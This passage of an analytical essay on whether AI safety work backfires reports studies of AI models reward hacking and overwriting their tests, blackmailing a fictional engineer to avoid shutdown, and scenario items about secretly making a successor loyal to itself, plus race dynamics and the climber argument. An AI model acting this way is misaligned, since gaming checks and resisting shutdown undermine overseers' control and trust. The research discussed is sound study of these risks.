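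The best-known grant came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected most of the benefit to come from influencing how OpenAI approached safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were advisers to the foundation and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant made up roughly a fifth of the donations OpenAI's non-profit received, but OpenAI already existed by then, and Microsoft invested far more, $1 billion, in 2019.

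Anthropic had the closest ties to the safety community. Alexander describes Amodei as the leader of a faction at OpenAI that put safety first and usually lost to Greg Brockman's more commercial faction. Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a leading donor to effective altruist causes and later convicted of fraud, led the $580 million second round in 2022.

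What would have happened otherwise is clearest for DeepMind's early funding. Few investors in 2010 would have backed a company pursuing general intelligence, so Thiel's and Tallinn's money would have been hard to replace. Raising money would have been much easier by 2013, because neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests and large companies were hiring the researchers who built them. Without its early backers, DeepMind might have started two or three years later, or its founders might have gone to work for Google.

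A delay to DeepMind could have affected OpenAI and Anthropic, since Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly to compete with DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. But Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, had its own neural network research group, and Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017 for ordinary language tasks. Christiano points out that Alec Radford, who introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI, wasn't working on alignment either. However, fear of AI had helped create OpenAI.

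Without Anthropic, its founders would probably have kept training models elsewhere, so the company's main effect may have been to add a strong competitor. Anthropic now does more than keep up with its rivals. On its own capability index, its best public model scored 179.4 in November 2026, compared with 176.4 for OpenAI's, although Anthropic tested its own models in their most favourable settings. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have helped it move just as fast, but it would have faced less competitive pressure.

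Altman's email also shows that a warning can lead people to do the opposite of what its author wants, since Bostrom had not advised his readers to start AI companies.

### The idea of a race

Companies that believe somebody will build powerful AI anyway will race to build it if the first to do so also seems likely to gain lasting power over everyone else. Suppose a company thinks that pausing for safety tests would lower its chance of finishing first by 10 percentage points. If finishing first is worth $100 billion, the pause costs $10 billion on average. If finishing first means controlling most of the world economy and is worth $100 trillion, the same pause costs $10 trillion. A risk of extinction should make every company more careful, but a company that pauses alone bears the full cost and removes only its own part of the danger.

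In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an AI race and talk of one could each encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The competition was partly real, since research groups were competing for a small number of skilled people and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked how people might describe the same developments in ways that encouraged cooperation. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argued that describing AI development as an arms race misjudged the risks and created new ones.

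By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was more critical. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the supposed race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost all the people promoting the strong version of the story are in the West, where many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. He thinks the actual race is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also concludes that only Washington seems to be spreading the idea of a race to superintelligence.

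China can be a serious competitor in AI without wanting superintelligence. In 2017 it set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American officials who worry about Chinese drones or cyberattacks already have a reason to hurry. The claim that China is racing to build superintelligence can also become true if enough people believe it. China's leaders may well start to race if they conclude that Washington is trying to gain permanent dominance through AI.

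People who care about safety bear some of the responsibility. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made it widely known that the first group to build a superintelligent system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had to build it before China did. The same year, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in powerful AI and use that lead to bring other countries into the coalition on good terms.

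Other people came to see AI as a contest without the influence of safety writers. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Journalists who spoke privately to senior Biden administration officials found that the conversation always came back to beating China, even though the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs. Lawfare describes how lobbyists used the race with China to argue for a moratorium on state AI laws, which safety groups had little reason to want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), itself a work of safety research, treats an AI race as one of the main sources of danger. Safety writers probably did less to start the rivalry than to make it seem more important, by spreading the idea that the winner might take everything.

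An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy what the leader has learned. If so, coming first is worth far less than $100 trillion, and a pause would sacrifice far less than it seems to. A useful technique from a safety team would also soon reach every competitor.

Even attempts to slow the race can give competitors a reason to go faster. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures to discuss limits with OpenAI, which had already published its own figures. But his charts also revealed three unreleased models, the latest of which scored 186.3 on the capability index, almost seven points above Anthropic's best public model. Rivals now have a better idea of how far behind they are.

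### Safety and national security

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using the supposed arms race to weaken military safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed ways to assess the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

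No legislature or international body has set comparable limits for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI developers and safety organisations have taken on that role, and argue that the danger of losing to China or of human extinction justifies adopting AI quickly. They have also borrowed terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They fear that rapid adoption, which is meant to strengthen the United States, would weaken it by leaving the armed forces with systems that fail in combat or that an enemy can hack.

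The argument conflates two fears. People who fear extinction have good reason to keep unreliable AI away from weapons. Their fear supports rapid military adoption only if they also assume that the United States must stay ahead to prevent something worse. Aschenbrenner assumes something like this, but the pause letter's supporters called for every laboratory to stop, so they don't belong in the same group. Armed forces also want AI for ordinary reasons, such as analysing images faster, and might have relaxed their standards even if they had never heard about existential risk.

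The point about language is easier to check. An aviation regulator expects a safety case to show, with evidence, that an aircraft meets a fixed standard. An AI developer can choose both the standard and the tests and still call the result a safety case, and an official who knows the older meaning may trust it too much. Starr's approach is also limited, because engineers can estimate deaths from a reactor partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI system escaping human control. Many safety researchers would still welcome Khlaaf and Myers West's proposal that military AI should meet established standards before anyone relies on it.

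### Whether safety gains more than capability

A safety project can speed up AI and still be worthwhile. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", the principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Applied to AI research, this principle gives a test called differential progress, which a project passes if it advances safety more than it advances dangerous capabilities.

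Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and reliable methods of controlling it are twelve years away, a gap of two years. A project that brings the methods forward by six weeks and dangerous AI forward by two weeks shortens the gap by four weeks. If it instead brought dangerous AI forward by eight weeks, the gap would grow by two weeks, even if its safety research were excellent.

Nobody knows how to measure either number. A higher score on an honesty test can't be converted into weeks, and Ren and colleagues found that many safety scores rise with general ability. The loss also depends on which weeks disappear. Christiano argues that bringing a ChatGPT-style public awakening forward by a week did little harm, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. If the public response and dangerous AI both arrive a week earlier, safety researchers lose a week at the beginning,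 when there are few of them. If only dangerous AI arrives earlier, they lose a week at the end, when there are probably many more of them and they can study models much more like the dangerous ones.

Capability gains can also make models safer. Kaplan published scores from an automated test for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that had the same post-training. Lower scores are better, and they fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He concludes that a limit on pre-training alone might backfire, because companies would put smaller models through more intensive reinforcement learning, and any mistake in how they reward a model could teach it to misbehave. He acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

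If he is right, some research that looks like pure capability work passes the test. If better behaviour only lets developers build more powerful models before something goes badly wrong, even a real safety gain might fail it. Researchers could at least measure part of the spillover by counting how often developers use methods from safety papers to make models more capable, and how often safety teams use methods from capability papers. Human-feedback training would be among the safety methods developers use most, but counting its uses wouldn't show how long they would have taken to invent it themselves.

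## Can writing about dangerous AI make models more dangerous?

Safety researchers may also affect AI models through what they publish. Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, including papers, forum posts and news stories about AI systems that lie to their makers, resist being switched off or seize power. Safety researchers write much of the material about such systems. If a model learns from this material how AI systems behave, and then behaves that way, warnings about dangerous AI could help produce dangerous AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay.

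### From description to behaviour

When a user tells a pre-trained model that it is an AI assistant and describes a situation, the model predicts what an assistant would do based on the AI assistants in its training text. If the AI characters in that text usually copy themselves to another computer when someone threatens to delete them, the model may predict that the assistant would do the same.

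Learning facts about misbehaviour is different from becoming more likely to misbehave. A model has to know what blackmail is to recognise it, refuse to help with it or write a crime novel about it. An experiment supports the worry only if it shows that reading about misbehaving AI changes what a model does.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used a model to write two sets of imitation web documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Both sets mentioned reward hacking about equally often and neither demonstrated it, so they differed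 mainly in what they claimed about Claude.

The researchers then trained several models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the documents that called Claude a cheat, and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the other set. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent with the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent with the second. One model showed no rise, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The most blatant cheating stayed rare. After a little further training, Haiku tried to overwrite its tests in 0.09 per cent of cases if it had been trained on the first set, and in 0.02 per cent if it had been trained on neither.

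### Models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues trained models on their documents after pre-training had finished. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled the text about AI in the training data from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining.

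A blocklist removed most text about AI from one model's training data, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Other models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or behaved well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about AI systems escaping human control. In it, the model must design its own successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model itself while fooling the evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and tested whether any effect spread to situations the documents did not cover.

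The table shows the share of harmful answers. In the last column, all the models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
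| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before post-training, the results mostly went in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Spreading documents about misbehaving AI throughout training raised the share of harmful answers by 6 points, but only on questions about situations the documents covered. Documents of the same kind had a much larger effect when they came last. Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect on questions about both covered and uncovered situations.

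Only the comparison between the first two rows tests the effect of AI text in the amount the web naturally contains. It suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse, but it can't show that safety research is responsible, because the blocklist also removed novels, news and general discussion of AI.

Part of the gap may also be an artefact. The model trained on ordinary text gave harmful answers 45 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. It also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position. Because Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, this tendency would push its score towards 50 per cent whatever it had learned about AI. They trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance between training runs.

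### Does later training remove the effect?

Some readers of *AI 2027* told the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, that publishing such a scenario might help bring it about. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training shapes a model's behaviour far more than pre-training does. Claude's pre-training data included plenty of science fiction, but Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The group also expects pre-training to matter less as companies spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. The June 2026 list of ways safety work could backfire also calls the effect minor, for similar reasons.

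Hu and colleagues' results mostly support this reply. Realistic post-training brought attempts to overwrite tests back to about zero and removed nearly all the increase in deception. Slight increases in milder reward hacking remained, some small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tried each post-training method separately, so a company's full sequence would probably have removed more.

In an additional, less reassuring experiment, they trained models to be helpful until the models showed very little focus on reward, then put them in a setting that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude's reward hacking became substantially more focused on reward, apparently because post-training had hidden the tendency without removing it.

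Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout gave harmful answers less often than the one trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent compared with 34. The model trained on such documents only at the end gave harmful answers more often than either. One possible explanation is that misbehaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. If so, some writing about dangerous AI may make models safer.

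Safety papers and essays are normally scattered through the web text used in pre-training, a situation closer to the condition where the harm disappeared. They could have more influence if developers selected them for the high-quality text used later in training. The post-training in this study was also a weak test of the objection, because its safety examples mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking.

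In March 2026 OpenAI tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Its paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, compares three versions of the model: one trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and similar problems, but left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask the documents' effect.

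On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions still ranked as the hypothesis predicts, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the versions trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the version trained on neither. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. The agent tests are the closest of the three kinds to the break-ins of 2026, so they count for more than the multiple-choice questions. The effect faded even though the models had no safety training.

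Anthropic has found signs that pre-training can still affect models' behavior where safety training has gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think the models treated the unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what they had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

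They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This shows that text about AI can change how a model acts as an agent, which OpenAI had not found. But good examples might help whatever the cause of the blackmail was, so the result doesn't show that science fiction caused it. To find out, Anthropic would have to remove the fiction from the training data and train the model again. If the fiction did turn out to be the cause, novelists and screenwriters would be more at fault than safety researchers.

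The objection therefore holds for most behaviour that post-training covers. It is weaker for situations that developers didn't anticipate, which are the ones safety researchers worry about most.

### How realistic the experiments were

In most of these experiments, models were trained on far more text about misbehaving AI than ordinary training would include. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion synthetic tokens to pre-training. They generated nearly 2,800 documents about misbehaviour for each situation in the article questions. No real community has written thousands of articles about whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The model trained on such documents only at the end got half of its last billion tokens from them.

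Hu and colleagues made three training passes over 149.9 million tokens about Claude's supposed cheating, with no other text mixed in. They call this volume a key limitation. The documents also named Claude, which may have had a stronger effect than stories about AI in general would.

The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the ordinary pre-training text. That is much more than the 1 per cent of synthetic text, but it includes general discussion of AI, much of which has nothing to do with misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues don't estimate how much of the flagged text describes misbehaving AI, or how much of that came from safety researchers.

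The AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". That is a good defence of one essay, but not of the whole literature, because the effects of many essays could add up. Turner himself described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

### Filtering, marking and adding text

AI companies can filter descriptions of misbehaving AI out of their training data while leaving them online for people to read. This does little direct harm to open research, but a model that has never read about deception by AI may be less useful to people who study such deception and worse at recognising what it should avoid. In Tice and colleagues' study, once they had added documents about well-behaved AI, filtering reduced harmful answers after post-training only from 9 to 7 per cent.

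Filtering makes more sense when the facts themselves are dangerous. A detailed account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model detect when it is being monitored, even if training on it didn't change the model's character. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still want to remove such material.

Labelling text is a gentler option, one of several Turner has discussed. In conditional pre-training, developers label training text as desirable or undesirable. The model learns from both kinds, and developers later use the desirable label to steer its behaviour. Authors and websites could help by labelling their own work, or by asking companies not to collect it, though not every company would comply. Labelling takes authors little effort, but somebody has to decide whether a paper that describes deception to help prevent it counts as undesirable.

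The third remedy is to add text about well-behaved AI. This doesn't restrict anyone's research, and Tice and colleagues found that it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 points. But their fictional stories worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, though Anthropic's stories helped.

The benefit can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who chose ships' crews according to a charter of rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of those examples to favour profit cut that to 13 per cent, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. A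 developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about harmful text. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose profit 92 per cent of the time, but only 46 per cent after the researchers changed 2 per cent of its practice examples to favour the charter. A few later examples may therefore override bad influences as well as good ones.

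Other studies of adding text to training data have produced conflicting results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that learned to cheat in training and then began to misbehave more generally. Documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour eliminated the general misbehaviour. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that synthetic documents did not protect against such misbehaviour, and Tice and colleagues' attempt to prevent a similar effect also failed.

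Researchers could also publish less. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by Hu and colleagues' study, advises people to limit public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and otherwise supports openness. Even this limited secrecy has serious drawbacks, because outsiders can't check a threat they haven't heard of or build defences against it, and legislators can't require companies to test for it. Since a company can keep a published paper out of its training data, it is hard to justify secrecy solely by the risk that models will learn from the paper. Secrecy makes more sense when people might misuse the information.

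### Treating AI systems as adversaries

Treating AI systems as adversaries could also make them less cooperative, though researchers have tested this much less. Safety researchers monitor models, restrict what they can do and deceive them with staged temptations. If models imitate human characters closely enough, one that experiences or reads about such treatment might act like a resentful prisoner and hide its mistakes. If AI systems have welfare, the treatment might also wrong them, even when it protects people. The closest evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who added about 12,000 stories to a model's training, many about AI characters that set healthy boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Blackmail and other misbehaviour in tests fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3. But the researchers don't know whether the characters' psychological health mattered or whether any stories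 about kind AI would have worked, and they didn't test how a model responds to being treated as an enemy.

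## Could safety work do more harm than good overall?

Safety work could have every cost described so far and still be worthwhile if it prevented enough harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that it could do harm by succeeding. If safety measures prevent AI failures for a time, they may only postpone a disaster until AI is powerful enough to make it much worse. The three philosophers, whose paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025, accept that AI threatens humanity. They present the argument as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion.

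### The doomed climber

A climber four feet up a rock face asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain she can't finish the climb. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but with chalk she will get higher and the fall may kill her. You should therefore refuse, even though chalk is a safety device.

The version for AI has four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur.
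2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The argument is about expected outcomes, so a lucky exception doesn't refute it. A high fall onto pillows may hurt less than a low fall onto spikes, but higher falls can still be worse on average.

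Much depends on what counts as a failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. By that standard, the break-ins of 2026 were not failures, and even an early failure would be a major disaster. The definition also fits the climber example badly, because there they define failure as a fatal fall, yet the reason for refusing the chalk was that an early fall would only break bones. They say other definitions would work too, though the choice is "delicate".

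The philosophers don't object to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars more powerful. Their argument applies to a technology that keeps gaining power, and to safety measures that help it do so. A pause in AI development is also a safety measure, but it is meant to hold that power back. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader complained that the philosophers had overlooked this, but they do mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument. The argument is a much bigger problem for people who build filters and monitoring systems than for supporters of the pause letter.

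The comparison premise is a claim about what would happen without the safety measure. If companies would build equally powerful systems anyway, the measure doesn't make an eventual failure any worse. A commenter in the same discussion points out that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods. But if safety work allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6.2 Astra two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it helped the company move to more powerful systems.

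Wei Dai makes a more selective version of the argument, which gives researchers a reason to change what they work on but not to stop. Anthony DiGiovanni quotes it in *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*. Executives and officials can easily recognise some safety problems, and will probably hold a model back until somebody solves them. Other problems are obscure or hard to understand, and a company may release a model that still has them. Research on the obvious problems can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time to solve the obscure ones.

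### How reliable a safety measure has to be

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI fails early and does 4 units of damage without a safety measure, but fails later and does 25 with it. If failure is still certain, the measure adds 21 units of damage. But if the measure has a probability *p* of preventing failure, the expected damage is 25 × (1 − *p*), which is no more than 4 when *p* is at least 0.84. If people could also cap the later damage at 10, a probability of 0.6 would be enough, because 10 × 0.4 is 4.

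In general, *p* has to be at least 1 − *a*/*b*, where *a* is the early damage (always 4 in the table) and *b* is the later damage.

| Damage from the later failure | Chance of no failure the measure must provide |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 400 | 99% |
| 4,000 | 99.9% |

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne sort the possible replies into three kinds. Optimists think safety measures can become reliable enough to prevent failure. Mitigators want to limit the damage when failure occurs. Holists think it is a mistake to judge a measure by the first failure alone.

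### Can safety keep up with danger?

When safety work makes disasters rarer, the next one comes later, and the philosophers expect a later disaster to be worse. To do good overall, safety work has to improve safety faster than danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will.

One obstacle to AI safety has been called bottlenecking. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a limit to how reliable any of these can be. Another obstacle is the perfection barrier. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Safety needs this kind of precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random.

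The philosophers argue that the balance between power and protection would still shift back and forth even if, as an optimist might hope, AI itself were used to improve safety so that both grew together. They call this equilibrium fluctuation. If Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, Superman may be ahead most of the time, but the first time he falls behind will be a disaster, and the later that happens, the worse it will be.

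Cappelen and Hawthorne took these ideas further in *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper with Simon Goldstein, which considers how small risks add up over a few thousand years. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 years is 63 per cent. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by a hundredth of its value each year, the total chance stays below 10 per cent over any length of time. Fallible safeguards therefore don't make disaster certain if the risk falls fast enough. Equilibrium fluctuation gives reason to doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly, but doesn't prove that it can't.

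The later paper doesn't treat the destruction of humanity as certain either. It describes four ways to survive: scientists can't build extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals give it no reason to destroy us, or people can detect and disable any systems that would destroy us. If each has a 50 per cent chance of success when the previous ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

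Some of the pessimism behind these figures is disputed. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that nation states have conflicting goals and seek power, but that this alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that they had only meant to lower confidence in alignment, not to prove that it would fail. They added that states deter one another because they have comparable power, which people and a superintelligent AI might not have.

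Someone can be sure that an event will kill 10,000 people without being sure that humanity will end, which is much less likely. The climber argument is most alarming when the later failure is the end of humanity, but even its supporters can't assume that this failure is certain. They have to show that safety measures fall short of a threshold like those in the table, and nobody can estimate *p* well enough to do that.

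### Softening the fall

Mitigation aims to limit the damage if prevention fails. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as preparing antiviral drugs when an AI system is about to infect somebody with a dangerous virus, but they doubt that it would work against the largest disasters. Emergency plans depend on the same fallible people and institutions as prevention does. It is also easier to cause harm than to undo its effects, and deaths can't be undone at all.

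Mitigation could make matters worse by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage is the square of the AI's power when it fails, so that a failure at power 2 does 4 units of damage and a failure at power 5 does 25. If AI always fails at power 5, the expected damage is 25. If it is equally likely to fail at power 2 or power 8, the average power is still 5, but the expected damage is (4 + 64)/2, or 34, because the later failure adds more damage than the earlier one avoids.

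This shows what could go wrong, but the philosophers give no evidence that mitigation spreads failures out in this way. They also concede that some measures could both put off a failure and reduce its damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, and she could also grab them to slow her fall, so a higher fall might do her less harm. In the invented example, a measure that capped the later damage below 4 would be worth having even if failure were certain.

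### After the first failure

The holists' best example is a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be on the town and will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths will fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Anyone who tried to minimise deaths in the first attack would let the village die without saving anyone else.

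Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will come. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Safety measures might also bring the final disaster forward, since AI that seems safe attracts money and develops faster. Other holists think AI's benefits would outweigh even a final catastrophe, which the philosophers call a gamble on very uncertain effects. Some holists think a serious first failure would teach people more than a mild one. The philosophers answer that if safety makes one climb worse, it will make every later climb worse too.

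That last answer assumes the climbs don't affect one another. In the invented example, let *r* be the probability that development resumes after the small failure and the large one happens anyway. Without the safety measure, the expected damage is now 4 + 25*r*, so the measure is worth having if *p* is at least 0.84 − *r*, assuming the large failure happens only once.

| Chance that the large failure follows the small one | Chance of no failure the measure must provide |
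|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 84% or more | 0 |

Even a measure that prevents only the small failure does no harm on average if the large failure is at least 84 per cent likely to follow the small one. The climber argument therefore depends on small disasters doing a great deal to prevent large ones.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think safety work might do more harm than good overall. They imagine that in 2030, safety technology stops an AI system that could have destroyed a small city. Because no disaster happens, nobody restricts AI research. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned such research in time.

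Harm from a technology sometimes leads people to abandon or restrict it, but not always. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and neither toll has led to a ban. The philosophers overstate their best example, that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The Vogtle plant in Georgia, which already had two reactors, opened two more in 2023 and 2024.

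The AI incidents of 2026 are the most relevant evidence so far. OpenAI briefly paused some training, but development continued, so incidents on that scale evidently aren't enough to stop it. An accident that killed thousands of people might have a very different effect.

In the later paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident, or a near miss, into support for a ban. They think people who adopt this strategy may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over licences that prevent them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. They also point out that companies could describe an accident as a fixable glitch, and that a deceptive AI might behave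 well until it was too powerful to stop, so there might be no warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them, only using them when they occur. But by their own account, choosing liability over licensing would probably prevent fewer accidents.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on job losses instead. They think rapid automation could turn workers everywhere against AI, so campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften it. This strategy has the same moral difficulty, since it would harm people now to win their support later. It may not work either. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, and a ban that workers won in Europe wouldn't bind China or the United States.

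### Spending the safety gain

A safety improvement can also fail because people respond by taking more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. A driver with a seatbelt, for example, may drive a little faster. Usually this cancels only part of the safety gain, but competition can make the effect larger.

Suppose the risk of disaster from an AI system is 1 per cent for each unit of performance, and a company builds a system with a performance of 10, so the risk is 10 per cent. Researchers then halve the risk at every level of performance. If the company builds the same system, the risk falls to 5 per cent. If it builds one with a performance of 16, the risk is 8 per cent. At 20 the risk is back to 10 per cent, and above 20 it is higher than it was before the safety research.

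*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models competing companies that trade off safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough, because each company uses it to try to beat its rivals with a more capable but riskier system. In the model, a breakthrough can also increase overall risk, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement scales and how companies win. Modeling Cooperation calls such an increase highly unlikely in practice.

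The model also implies that safety research helps most when companies are reckless. A company that doesn't care about safety already builds the most capable system it can, so it can't easily respond to a safety gain by building a riskier one. A fairly careful company has been holding back, so a small safety gain may encourage it to take more risk, and only large gains are sure to help. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance, as human-feedback training arguably did.

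How much safety a company gives up depends on how badly it wants to win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential 2016 race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* is the enmity between competitors. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

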